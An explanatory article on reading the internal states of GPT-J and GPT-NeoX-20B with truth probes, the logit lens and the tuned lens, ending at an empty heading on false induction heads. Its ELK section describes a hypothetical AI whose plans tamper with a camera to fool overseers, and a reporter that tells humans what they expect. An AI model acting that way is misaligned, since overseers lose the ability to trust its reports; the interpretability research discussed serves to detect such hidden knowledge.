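# Truth probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

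## The two models and how their internal states are read

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models in full, released the large language models GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022. A language model predicts how a text continues. Before each prediction, it computes a long series of intermediate results, which are unlabeled lists of numbers. Researchers used these two models and some related models to find out what information those numbers contain before an answer appears. Some looked for a direction in the numbers that separates true statements from false ones. Others used tools called the logit lens and the tuned lens to turn the numbers at each stage into a provisional guess at the next word.

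### Two open models

GPT-J has about 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. EleutherAI's model card lists 28 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words). InfoQ (2021) reported that training covered 402 billion tokens and took about five weeks on Google's TPU chips. According to EleutherAI, GPT-J was the largest public model in the style of OpenAI's GPT-3 when it was released.

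GPT-NeoX-20B came a year later, with 20 billion parameters. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report that it has 44 layers and a width of 6,144, and that it was trained for 150,000 steps of roughly 3.15 million tokens each, or about 470 billion tokens in all. They describe its architecture as almost identical to GPT-J's. But EleutherAI trained the two models with different code, tokenizers and amounts of text, so a difference between them in an experiment need not come from scale.

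Both models were trained to predict the next token in the Pile, a collection of more than 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, including medical papers, web pages, books, film subtitles, program code and the Enron emails. The training loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so if either model represents the difference between true and false sentences, it does so because that difference helped to predict text.

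To read a model's intermediate states, a researcher has to run the model and record the values its intermediate layers produce. A commercial interface that returns only text does not allow this. Black and colleagues released GPT-NeoX-20B's weights partly to support this kind of research in AI safety and mechanistic interpretability (the reverse-engineering of a network's computations).

Both models are far behind current ones. Willison (2023), a software developer, was already calling GPT-J "a much older model" in March of that year. In Black and colleagues' tests, with no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 24% of two-digit additions right and GPT-NeoX-20B got 57%. Neither reached 2% on competition problems in algebra, geometry or number theory. This weakness matters for the search for hidden truths, because a model that cannot work out an answer probably has no correct answer inside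 it to find.

### From a token to a prediction

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is". The tokenizer cuts it into tokens, and GPT-J builds up a separate vector for each position. Take the last one, "is". The model looks up that token's row in its embedding matrix, a list of 4,096 numbers, and this row is the starting vector $h_0$. Then come the 28 layers. Each computes a correction of the same length and adds it to what is already there. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

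$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l).$$

The vector $h_l$ is the hidden state after $l$ layers, and $F_l$ is the correction that the next layer adds. The correction has two parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, which is the only way anything about "France" can reach the position of "is" (the formula leaves those other positions out to stay short). A feed-forward block works on each position by itself. In many transformers the feed-forward block waits for the attention block's result. In GPT-J the two run side by side on the same normalised input, and the layer adds both outputs at once:

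$$x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

GPT-NeoX-20B follows the same scheme as GPT-J, except that its attention and feed-forward blocks each have their own normalisation. Black and colleagues attribute this to an oversight in their code, which they noticed too late to restart training. Later small-scale tests showed no effect on performance.

Because every layer only adds, the hidden state is a running sum, and researchers call this sum the residual stream. Written out for a model with $L$ layers,

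$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k).$$

GPT-J's state after layer 10, for example, is its final state minus whatever the remaining 18 layers contribute.

Two operations turn the final state into a prediction. A normalisation step (LayerNorm) centres and rescales the vector. The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one column for each vocabulary item, then converts it into one score per token. These scores are the logits, $z = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_L)\,W_U$, and the softmax function makes them into probabilities:

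$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. If " Paris" has the highest logit and the user asks for the most likely next token, the model outputs " Paris".

The lenses depend on the hidden state having the same length at every depth, which allows the final normalisation and the unembedding to be applied to a vector from layer 10 as well as one from layer 28. This does not guarantee a meaningful result, because training fitted the unembedding only to final states. In GPT-NeoX-20B the unembedding is also a separate matrix from the embedding, so the architecture gives no reason to expect meaningful output from vectors near the input.

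### Perplexity and KL divergence

Two measures of prediction quality recur in this work. A simple example illustrates both, in which the vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" and "no", and the model's final layer gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2.

Perplexity compares predictions with the text that actually occurred. Over $T$ positions it is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

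where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Say the text has two positions, the model makes the same 0.8/0.2 prediction at each, and the tokens turn out to be "yes" and then "no". The probabilities of the tokens that occurred are 0.8 and 0.2, and the perplexity is $1/\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 2.5$. A coin-flipper who gives 0.5 every time scores 2, which is better, because the formula punishes confident mistakes heavily. Had the text been "yes, yes", the model would have scored 1.25. One can read the number as a count of equally likely options: EleutherAI's model card gives GPT-J a perplexity of 3.99 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, as if it were choosing among four words. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has 10.63.

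KL divergence compares two distributions with each other and does not look at the text at all. For distributions $p$ and $q$, in bits,

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

If a lens decodes some middle layer as $q$ = (0.5, 0.5) while the final layer has $p$ = (0.8, 0.2), the divergence is $0.8\log_2 1.6 + 0.2\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.28$ bits. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ changes the result to about 0.32 bits. The divergence is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens to make this divergence small, and they also report perplexity. A small divergence means that the middle layer's decoded distribution is close to the model's final prediction, whether that prediction is right or wrong.

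### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a model whose weights stay fixed. A linear probe, the usual choice, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability, $\sigma(\theta^{\top} h + b)$. For GPT-J, the probe has 4,096 weights and one constant. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe's output depends only on how far a state lies along that direction.

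Training a supervised probe means finding the weights that best reproduce the labels on a set of examples, such as a few hundred statements marked true or false. Logistic regression is the standard method. An unsupervised probe has no labels, so its designer must find some other property that the right direction should have. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) chose logical consistency, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

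A probe with 90% accuracy shows that a model's hidden states contain certain information, but the model may never use that information when it predicts. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that the model and the probe are trained separately. The probe's score is computed without reference to the model's own task.

Several results in Belinkov's review lend this worry some support. Probes can extract much information even from networks with random weights. Hewitt and Liang gave probes a control task with randomly assigned labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising, and found that non-linear probes often did well on it. Linear probes did much worse on the control task relative to the real one, which is one reason to prefer them. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property was useless for the task, and probes could still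 detect the property. Lovering and colleagues, however, found that the more easily a property could be extracted, the more the model's predictions agreed with it. This is a correlation across properties, so it does not establish whether a model uses any particular property.

The most direct way to test whether the model uses the direction is to erase it from the hidden state, or push the state along it, then run the remaining layers and check whether the output changes. Belrose and colleagues ask for causal experiments of this sort because probes can rely on features that play no part in the model's performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still urges care about what to conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

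Ordinary probing requires a separate classifier for each layer and a set of labels fixed in advance, whereas the logit lens uses the model's own output stage (Goswami and Bompilwar 2024, *Lenses*).

### False output and latent knowledge

A text predictor's output can be a poor guide to what it represents, which is why its internal states are worth reading. GPT-J's model card warns that the most likely next token is often not the one that gives the most accurate text. To measure this problem, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA* that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and scored the models' replies by hand. Asked whether it is possible to get turned into a vampire, GPT-J produced "Yes, it is possible to get turned into a vampire." Asked what SOS originally stood for, it produced "Save Our Ship", a common mistake.

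Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that are likely given the training text. They distinguish imitative falsehoods from errors like GPT-3's wrong product for 1241 × 123, where the model has not learned to multiply. More training should reduce the multiplication errors but could make imitative falsehoods worse, because a model that imitates its training text better reproduces the misconceptions in it more faithfully. GPT-J gave true answers to 26.8% of the questions, while a model of 125 million parameters from the same family gave true answers to 43.6%.

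The comparison makes the small model look better than it is, because a reply such as "No comment" counts as true on this test. Only 54% of the small model's replies were informative, compared with 90% of GPT-J's, and GPT-J gave more replies that were both true and informative (18.2% against 10.3%). These figures are consistent with GPT-J having learned both more facts and more myths. They cannot show that GPT-J represented the right answer when it gave the wrong one, and Lin and colleagues note that it would be hard to determine systematically whether a model "knows" an answer.

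A few months later, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, gave the general problem its name, often shortened to ELK. It describes a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond and a prediction model forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it is gone. To forecast that picture correctly, the model must in some form represent the tampering, which the humans cannot see because they see only the picture.

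The obvious remedy is to train an add-on, the reporter, to answer questions about what the model represents, using simple cases in which humans are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" translates what the model represents into human terms, while the "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would say. They score the same in training because their answers differ only when the humans are fooled. If the people who label the training cases ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

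A supervised truth probe runs the same risk on a small scale. Because its labels come from people, it may learn a direction for "people would call this true". Methods without labels are attractive for this reason, but they need another way to rule out directions other than truth. Burns and colleagues assume that few features besides truth will satisfy their consistency conditions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites unsupervised probing as one reason to think that models often have relevant knowledge before their outputs reliably express it.

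### Decodable, used, believed

Even if a probe can tell true from false in GPT-J, it doesn't follow that GPT-J "knows" what is true. There are three claims between the two, and they need different evidence. Suppose a probe on GPT-J's hidden states after layer 20 marks the vampire answer as false.

Information is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from the hidden state. Accuracy well above a sensible baseline on statements the probe has not seen is enough to support this. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since it might be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot recover.

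The model *uses* the information if its output depends on it. Showing this requires changing the hidden state along the probe's direction, running the remaining eight layers, and seeing the answers change as the interpretation predicts. If the answers don't change, the probe has found information that is present in GPT-J but doesn't affect its output, at least on those prompts.

The strongest claim is that the model *believes* the statement is false, and researchers disagree about what would establish this. Burns and colleagues put "beliefs" and "knowledge" in quotation marks. Even a direction that the model clearly uses might represent something other than its own view. Tracking what the current speaker thinks, or what an encyclopedia would say, helps a model predict human text, and for most ordinary statements these match the truth. To count as a belief, the representation should at least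 stay the same when the wording changes or when the prompt introduces a speaker who is wrong.

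## 2020–2021: the logit lens and its failure on GPT-Neo

The logit lens, unlike a probe, doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applying the output stage of OpenAI's GPT-2 to the vectors in the model's middle layers. These vectors often decoded into sensible next words. The method mostly failed on GPT-Neo, the family of models that EleutherAI released before GPT-J.

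### Setting the later layers to zero

The derivation, which Belrose and colleagues later wrote out, puts the running sum in place of the final hidden state, so that the model's logits are

$$z = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big) W_U.$$

This is exact for any layer. The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_l)\, W_U.$$

At the last layer, the lens returns the model's actual prediction because there are no later layers to delete. At earlier layers, it returns what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing, which never happens in training.

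The arithmetic is easier to follow in a toy model with three layers, a hidden state of two numbers, and a vocabulary of "Paris", "London" and "the". The unembedding columns are (1, 1) for "Paris", (1, −1) for "London" and (−1, 0) for "the". A word's logit is the first number in its column times the first number in the hidden state, plus the product of the two second numbers. The example leaves out normalisation because centring and rescaling two unequal numbers can only give (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The prompt is again "The capital of France is". The state after layer 1 is (−0.5, 0), layer 2 adds (1.5, 0.2), and layer 3 adds (0.5, 1.3).

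| Decoded after | Hidden state | Logits: Paris, London, the | Probabilities: Paris, London, the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (−0.5, 0) | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 21%, 21%, 58% |
| Layer 2 | (1, 0.2) | 1.2, 0.8, −1 | 56%, 38%, 6% |
| Layer 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 0, −1.5 | 94%, 5%, 1% |

The logit for "Paris" is −0.5 after layer 1. Layer 2 adds 1.7 and layer 3 adds 1.8, which gives a final logit of 3. Decoding after layer 1 leaves out what layers 2 and 3 add. The three rows of probabilities are the model's prediction trajectory for this prompt.

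### What the lens showed on GPT-2

Most of nostalgebraist's examples come from the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a hidden state of 1,600 numbers. The main test text was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. A chart showed the top decoded guess for each position and layer.

The lowest layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave shallow guesses, words of roughly the right part of speech or style, and then better guesses, which the upper layers refined. Not every position went through all of these phases. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the guesses at one point leaned towards "autoreceptor" before settling on the correct "autoregressive". After "model with 175", they passed through "million" and ended on a comma, while the real text had "billion". The lens correctly tracked the formation of a wrong answer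 here, because its readings converge on the model's output, not the actual text.

The top guess is only one token in a distribution over 50,257, so nostalgebraist also plotted the rank that each layer gave to the model's final choice. By the middle layers, the models had usually narrowed the candidates a great deal, even if the leading ones were still in the wrong order. KL divergence from the final prediction also mostly fell smoothly across layers. These results come from a handful of passages. Systematic measurements of the lens's perplexity and bias came only in 2023, with the tuned lens.

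GPT-2 behaved differently on one passage, which said that "when people say plasma" they sometimes mean a state of matter, and then continued "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the very last layers, where it reached the top. This surprised nostalgebraist, because the repetition is plain in the text and a simple copying rule would have been enough. In another test, on a text that kept repeating itself, the lower half of the network showed no sign of the pattern even after several repetitions. Barez and colleagues describe similar behaviour in tasks that require continuing an earlier pattern, where the decoded distribution can stay flat through the early and middle layers and settle on a token only in the last few.

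GPT-2's earlier layers may represent the repetition in a form that the unembedding does not turn into the word "plasma", so the word's late appearance does not show that the model represents the repetition only at the end. nostalgebraist gave a similar caveat, and chose the word "lens" because the method is one way of extracting information among others. The activations probably also contain information that no list of token scores can reveal.

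The post describes the lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step of processing. A belief here is a distribution over next tokens, which is much weaker than holding a statement to be true. If GPT-J is about to answer "Yes" to the vampire question, it "believes" "Yes" in this sense, whatever else it represents about vampires.

### Where the input goes

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so decoding the starting vector $h_0$ roughly gives back the input token. After a single layer, however, the decoded distribution was already more like the final output than like the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from early layers that resemble the input to late layers that resemble the output, and concluded from this result that GPT-2 discards its input immediately and works with predictions from then on.

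Readers of the post objected that KL divergence is not a distance, since it is asymmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality. A steep drop in divergence from the output is therefore poor evidence of a large move away from the input. Some of the drop comes from the formula. If the final prediction gives one token a probability of 1 and the decoded input gives it $2^{-40}$, the divergence is 40 bits. A first layer that only flattened the distribution over all 50,257 tokens would reduce the divergence to 15.6 bits, although a flat distribution contains no information about the next token.

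At the suggestion of two readers, nostalgebraist added plots comparing each layer directly with the input. These still showed a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Context mattered, and three commas in the same passage followed quite different paths. The first "plasma" in the copying example was strikingly well preserved. Nostalgebraist suggested that early layers might preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but this does not explain why the pieces "G" and "PT" faded in the GPT-3 abstract. The part of the original claim that still holds is that the input token quickly loses first place.

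A few months earlier, the same method had given nearly the opposite result on BERT, Google's 2018 language model. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied BERT's output layer to its intermediate states and got the input sentence back. In most of the models tested, the middle layers recovered more than 80% of the tokens. The two results are compatible, because BERT learns to restore hidden words in a sentence, while GPT-2 learns to predict the next token. For an ordinary visible word, BERT's natural output is the word itself. In both models, then, the middle layers decode into roughly the kind of output the last layer produces.

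### Why it works at all

A transformer could do the same computation as GPT-2 and still give meaningless logit lens readings. Each layer might, for example, first rotate its vector arbitrarily. The rotation would lose no information, but the unembedding would no longer decode the intermediate vectors correctly.

nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 does not behave like this. One is the residual connections: since each layer adds to the existing vector, leaving the vector as it is requires no effort, and the coordinates tend to stay the same unless something pushes them to change. The other is weight decay, a penalty in training on the sum of the squared weights. If we treat a weight as the size of a change, one change of size 1 costs 1, while ten changes of size 0.1 cost only 0.1 in total. The penalty therefore favours spreading a computation over many layers in small steps.

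This explains the smooth part of the trajectory but not the jump after the first layer, as the post acknowledges. One commenter found the jump unsurprising because the embedding depends on a single token and the first layer adds the rest of the context, often hundreds of words.

Residual connections make it easy for a model to learn shared coordinates across its layers, but there is also evidence that they don't force it to. Kao and colleagues point out that BERT-base and BERT-large both have residual connections and the same kind of normalisation, yet the input was much harder to recover from the early layers of BERT-large. The problem was more serious in GPT-Neo, which also has residual connections.

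### GPT-Neo and the last-block variant

In May 2021 nostalgebraist announced a new notebook that applied the logit lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo. Aryaman Arora later discussed the results on LessWrong (*All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*). The lens gave decent readings for GPT-2 at several sizes. For the smallest GPT-Neo, it gave wildly unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. Its results on the larger GPT-Neo models were still bad, though some layers were partly readable.

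The notebook also tried a variant of the method that keeps the model's last transformer block:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(h_l + F_{L-1}(h_l)\big)\, W_U.$$

One variant of the logit lens keeps the model's last block. To decode layer 10, for example, one feeds its hidden state directly into the last block, then normalises and unembeds as usual. The variant therefore includes any conversion the last block makes to put the hidden state into the form that the unembedding needs. According to nostalgebraist, it "dramatically helps" with some models. Belrose and colleagues called it only partially successful, and their example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo has no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32.

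The toy model shows both how the plain lens can fail and the drawback of the variant. Suppose the states after layers 1 and 2 each contain an extra (−3, 0). The other layers are adjusted for this, and layer 3 cancels it by adding (3, 0) on top of its usual (0.5, 1.3). The model's output is still 94% "Paris", but the plain lens now gives "the" more than 99% after layer 1 and 96% after layer 2, so it shows almost nothing of the trajectory in the table.

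If we keep the last block, and assume for simplicity that it adds the same (3.5, 1.3) to any state, the decoded state after layer 1 becomes (0, 1.3) and "Paris" gets 74%. The preference for Paris over London comes entirely from the last block, because the second number, the only one that separates the two cities, is 0 in the state after layer 1. In a real model, the last block can also use attention to bring in information from other positions, and here it receives states of a kind it never receives in normal operation. A sensible prediction from this variant is therefore weaker evidence about the middle layer than the same prediction from the plain lens.

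### The offset in GPT-Neo's embeddings

A possible cause of the failure emerged in November 2022, in a forum exchange between Arora and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Arora had noticed that the embedding vectors of the smallest GPT-Neo nearly all point the same way. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, and the average for these embeddings was 0.96, compared with 0.225 in the smallest GPT-2. Nanda found that every embedding contains the same large vector. The embeddings had an average length of 11.4, and their mean had a length of 11. Nanda measured an average similarity of 0.93, which dropped to 0.0024 when he subtracted the mean.

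Arora also tried decoding the embeddings directly. In GPT-2 this almost always returns the token that went in. In GPT-Neo it always returned the token with the longest vector, whatever the input. A short calculation shows how the offset can do this. Write the vector of token $v$ as $c + d_v$, where $c$ is the constant part and $d_v$ is the part specific to the token. GPT-Neo, like GPT-2, uses the same vectors to embed and to unembed, so if the input is token $t$, the logit of token $v$ is

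$$(c + d_t)\cdot(c + d_v) = (c\cdot c + c\cdot d_t) + c\cdot d_v + d_t\cdot d_v.$$

The bracket is the same for every $v$, so it cancels in the softmax. The last term favours the input token by about $11.4^2 - 11^2 \approx 9$. But $c \cdot d_v$ does not depend on the input, and it can be large because $c$ is 11 units long. If a token's vector extends 0.8 units further along $c$ than the input token's, this term adds about 9 more to its logit, which is enough to cancel the input token's advantage. As a result, the same few tokens get the highest logits whatever the input.

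If the offset stays in the residual stream until the last layers, it would distort the middle layers' readings in the same way, and keeping the last block would help because that block would remove the offset. Nanda similarly suggested that GPT-Neo's last block might in effect be part of its unembedding. Belrose and colleagues later found that the lens on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo systematically favours certain tokens until the very end of the network, which is consistent with this explanation. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the figures from the exchange cover only the embedding matrix, not how much of the offset survives in the middle layers.

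Later methods address the mismatch between layers more directly. For instance, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) replaces the later layers with their average linear effect on the final state, whereas the logit lens sets that effect to zero. This gives meaningful readings in some early layers where the logit lens does not, although roughly the first third of the model stays mostly unreadable.

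### No early readings on GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B

There appear to be no published logit-lens readings of GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B from 2020 or 2021. This is mostly because the GPT-Neo notebook came out a few weeks before GPT-J, and GPT-NeoX-20B did not exist until 2022. Memory limits may also have played a part. The package *transformer-utils*, which includes the logit lens, is described as being for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and its example loads a model with 2.7 billion parameters on a free online machine with about 12 GB of memory. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-J's weights alone would fill that memory.

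Results on GPT-Neo poorly predicted what the lens would show on the larger models. GPT-J has the same developer and training text as GPT-Neo but a different architecture. GPT-NeoX-20B has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the calculation above does not apply to it. Researchers had to try the lens on both models to learn whether their middle layers were readable.

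## 2022–2023: decoding the middle layers of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B under false examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, applied the lens to GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. They filled prompts with wrongly labelled examples and measured how often each layer's decoded prediction favoured the right label. The middle layers did clearly better than the full model in GPT-J, but only slightly better in GPT-NeoX-20B.

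Language models can imitate mistakes in their prompts. For example, a code model given badly written code is more likely to produce badly written code. But models often do well on a task without any examples, so Halawi and colleagues conjectured that a model shown false examples still encodes the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one. Recovering that answer is a small version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and the researchers can check the result because they already know the right answers.

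### Prompts with false labels

Each prompt contains some labelled examples followed by a new item. In SST-2, a set of film reviews, one example reads "Review: Well-rounded tribute. Answer: Positive." The prompt ends with a new review and the word "Answer:", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token.

Halawi and colleagues used 14 classification datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, opinions in tweets, paraphrase, logical inference and topic, plus a toy task of sorting objects into animals, plants and sports. The labels in a prompt were all correct, all permuted, random, or half correct and half permuted. Permuting gives every class the label of a different class, using the same mapping throughout the prompt. In AG News, for instance, every sports story might be labeled "Business" and every business story "Science". For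 each model and dataset, they drew 1,000 prompts with up to 40 examples each (20 for GPT-2, which accepts less text).

After 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower with half-correct labels. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J predicted the label that the false examples pointed to about twice as often after 40 examples as after none, so it was picking up the false pattern and not just making random errors.

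These figures are calibrated accuracies. Models often favor one label whatever the input. In MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, "True" tends to get more probability than "False" for both true and false items, so plain accuracy would be close to guessing even if "True" got somewhat more probability on true items than on false ones. To correct for this, Halawi and colleagues count a two-label prediction as right if the correct label's probability is above its median over the dataset. With $k$ labels, the threshold is the value that only the top $1/k$ of inputs exceed. A prediction that ignores the input therefore scores $1/k$, which averages about 37% over the 14 datasets.

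Calibrated accuracy measures how well the probabilities separate inputs with different labels, rather than how often a user would see the right answer. Without calibration, the early layers of GPT-J gave noisier results, sometimes no better than the baseline, but the middle layers still beat the full model on most datasets.

### Critical layers and overthinking

With correct labels, accuracy tended to rise with depth. With permuted labels, it followed a similar curve through the early layers, then diverged and fell. Halawi and colleagues call the layers where the curves separate the *critical layers* and locate them where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, the gap reaches that size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It does so at layers 10 to 13 in GPT-NeoX-20B and at layers 20 to 24 in GPT-2.

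They call the drop in accuracy that follows *overthinking*, because stopping the model early gives better answers than running it to the end. The table shows average calibrated accuracy over the 14 datasets, in percent. Early exit decodes the hidden state after layer 16 of GPT-J, layer 32 of GPT-NeoX-20B or layer 30 of GPT-2. The last two columns show results with only the attention blocks, or only the feed-forward blocks, deleted after the same layer. The gap is accuracy with correct labels minus accuracy with permuted labels.

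| Model | Labels | Full model | Early exit | No late attention | No late feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| | Correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| | Gap | 28.1 | 16.3 | 16.9 | 27.9 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| | Correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| | Gap | 16.5 | 16.1 | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | Permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
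| | Correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| | Gap | 12.2 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.6 |

With permuted labels, the full GPT-J scores at about chance. Removing its last 12 layers raises that score by 10.3 points and lowers the score with correct labels by only 1.5 points. Removing only the late attention blocks has nearly the same effect, while removing the late feed-forward blocks changes almost nothing, so the drop in GPT-J's score under permuted labels comes mainly from late attention.

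GPT-NeoX-20B gains 0.9 points from early exit. The standard error is about 1.5 points for a single dataset of 1,000 prompts and about 0.4 for the average over 14 datasets, if their errors are independent. Even then, the gain is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference. The model's gap hardly changes, from 16.5 to 16.1 points. The smaller gap of 12.0 points without late feed-forward blocks is misleading, because accuracy with correct labels on DBpedia fell from 90.4% to exactly zero. Guessing would score 7%, so the zero looks more like a numerical failure than a real effect.

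The exit layers help to explain why the two models differ. GPT-J's exit comes just after its critical layers, while GPT-NeoX-20B's comes about 20 layers after its critical layers, when the gap is nearly at its full size. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the false labels have their effect in the first third of the network, and the last 12 layers add nothing to the gap that early exit could remove. The models also differ in other ways, so scale may not be the reason for the different results.

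Even in GPT-J, some of the effect of the false labels appears before the late layers. After layer 16, with 12 layers still to run, the gap is already 16.3 points, or 58% of its final size, although Halawi and colleagues conclude that harmful imitation appears only late in the computation.

### What the middle layers of GPT-J "know"

After layer 16, GPT-J scores 64.0% with correct examples and 47.7% with permuted labels. The two scores would be equal if the model computed the same answer regardless of the examples and only later overwrote it. This test of the conjecture is slightly too strict, because correct examples also help the model, and a prompt with no examples would be a better benchmark. Still, permuted labels lower GPT-J's final score by 28.1 points, and early exit recovers only 10.3 of them. For GPT-NeoX-20B it recovers 0.9 of 16.5 points, so this experiment gives almost no support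 to the idea that the larger model computes more accurate answers internally than it outputs.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Here are GPT-J's scores under permuted labels, ordered by how much early exit helped:

| Dataset | Label words | Guessing | Full model | After layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | positive, negative, neutral | 33 | 35.2 | 66.3 |
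| SST-2 | mostly positive/negative or good/bad | 50 | 33.6 | 63.0 |
| DBpedia | 14 topics | 7 | 56.0 | 73.3 |
| AG News | 4 topics | 25 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| Poem Sentiment | positive, negative, no impact | 33 | 33.4 | 42.6 |
| RTE | True, False | 50 | 52.5 | 60.7 |
| Ethos | yes, no | 50 | 30.9 | 38.0 |
| MRPC | True, False | 50 | 49.7 | 56.5 |
| TweetEval-Hate | favor, against | 50 | 39.4 | 45.8 |
| TREC | 6 answer types | 17 | 14.6 | 20.7 |
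| TweetEval-Atheism | yes, no, neither | 33 | 22.1 | 26.8 |
| Medical Questions Pairs | equivalent, not | 50 | 43.9 | 47.5 |
| TweetEval-Feminist | yes, no, neither | 33 | 31.5 | 34.8 |
| SICK | True, False, Not sure | 33 | 26.1 | 25.3 |

Financial PhraseBank and SST-2 alone account for about 40% of the total gain. On six datasets (Ethos, SICK, Medical Questions Pairs and the three from TweetEval), the prediction decoded after layer 16 is still no better than guessing.

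The labels in the top five datasets are all words for sentiments or topics. A scathing review makes the word "negative" more likely in almost any context, whatever the examples in the prompt, but a pair of sentences has no similar link to the word "True". Poor ability at inference and paraphrase probably explains why GPT-J's middle layers show no hidden right answer on Medical Questions Pairs, where the model scores 55% even with correct labels. But the middle layers show none on SICK or Ethos either, where the model scores 63% and 71% with correct labels, well above guessing.

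SST-2 gives a cleaner comparison because Halawi and colleagues ran it with 15 prompt formats. Accuracy under false labels rose and then fell in ten of them, all of which use "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad" as labels. Four formats did not show this pattern: one uses "Yes" and "No", one uses "True" and "False", and two use the numbers 0 and 5. The remaining format, which uses "liked" and "hated", had low accuracy even with correct examples.

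This allows a less dramatic reading, in which the middle layers reflect what the label words usually mean and the later layers apply the new meanings from the prompt. A model that follows a consistent relabelling is doing what the examples show, so its answers need not count as false.

Halawi and colleagues tested this objection by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" in SST-2 with "A" and "B". Accuracy still fell in the late layers, but early exit no longer beat guessing. They concluded that the truth or falsity of the labels matters, and that GPT-J is not just learning an arbitrary code. The result rules out the possibility that GPT-J ignores what the label words mean. But the less dramatic reading also predicts this result, because "A" has no usual meaning for the middle layers to reflect.

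*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) later separated the two influences in Qwen3 models, splitting the preference between labels into a part that follows the examples and a part that follows word meaning. Under flipped labels, the two parts nearly cancelled in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, with a margin of −0.03 on the logit scale. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the examples outweighed word meaning by 1.05. The larger model also had more attention heads that suppress the word-meaning answer, 74 against 23. Larger models in this family therefore follow flipped labels more, whereas GPT-NeoX-20B follows them less than the smaller GPT-J. This is another reason not to treat those two as a test of scale.

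### False induction heads

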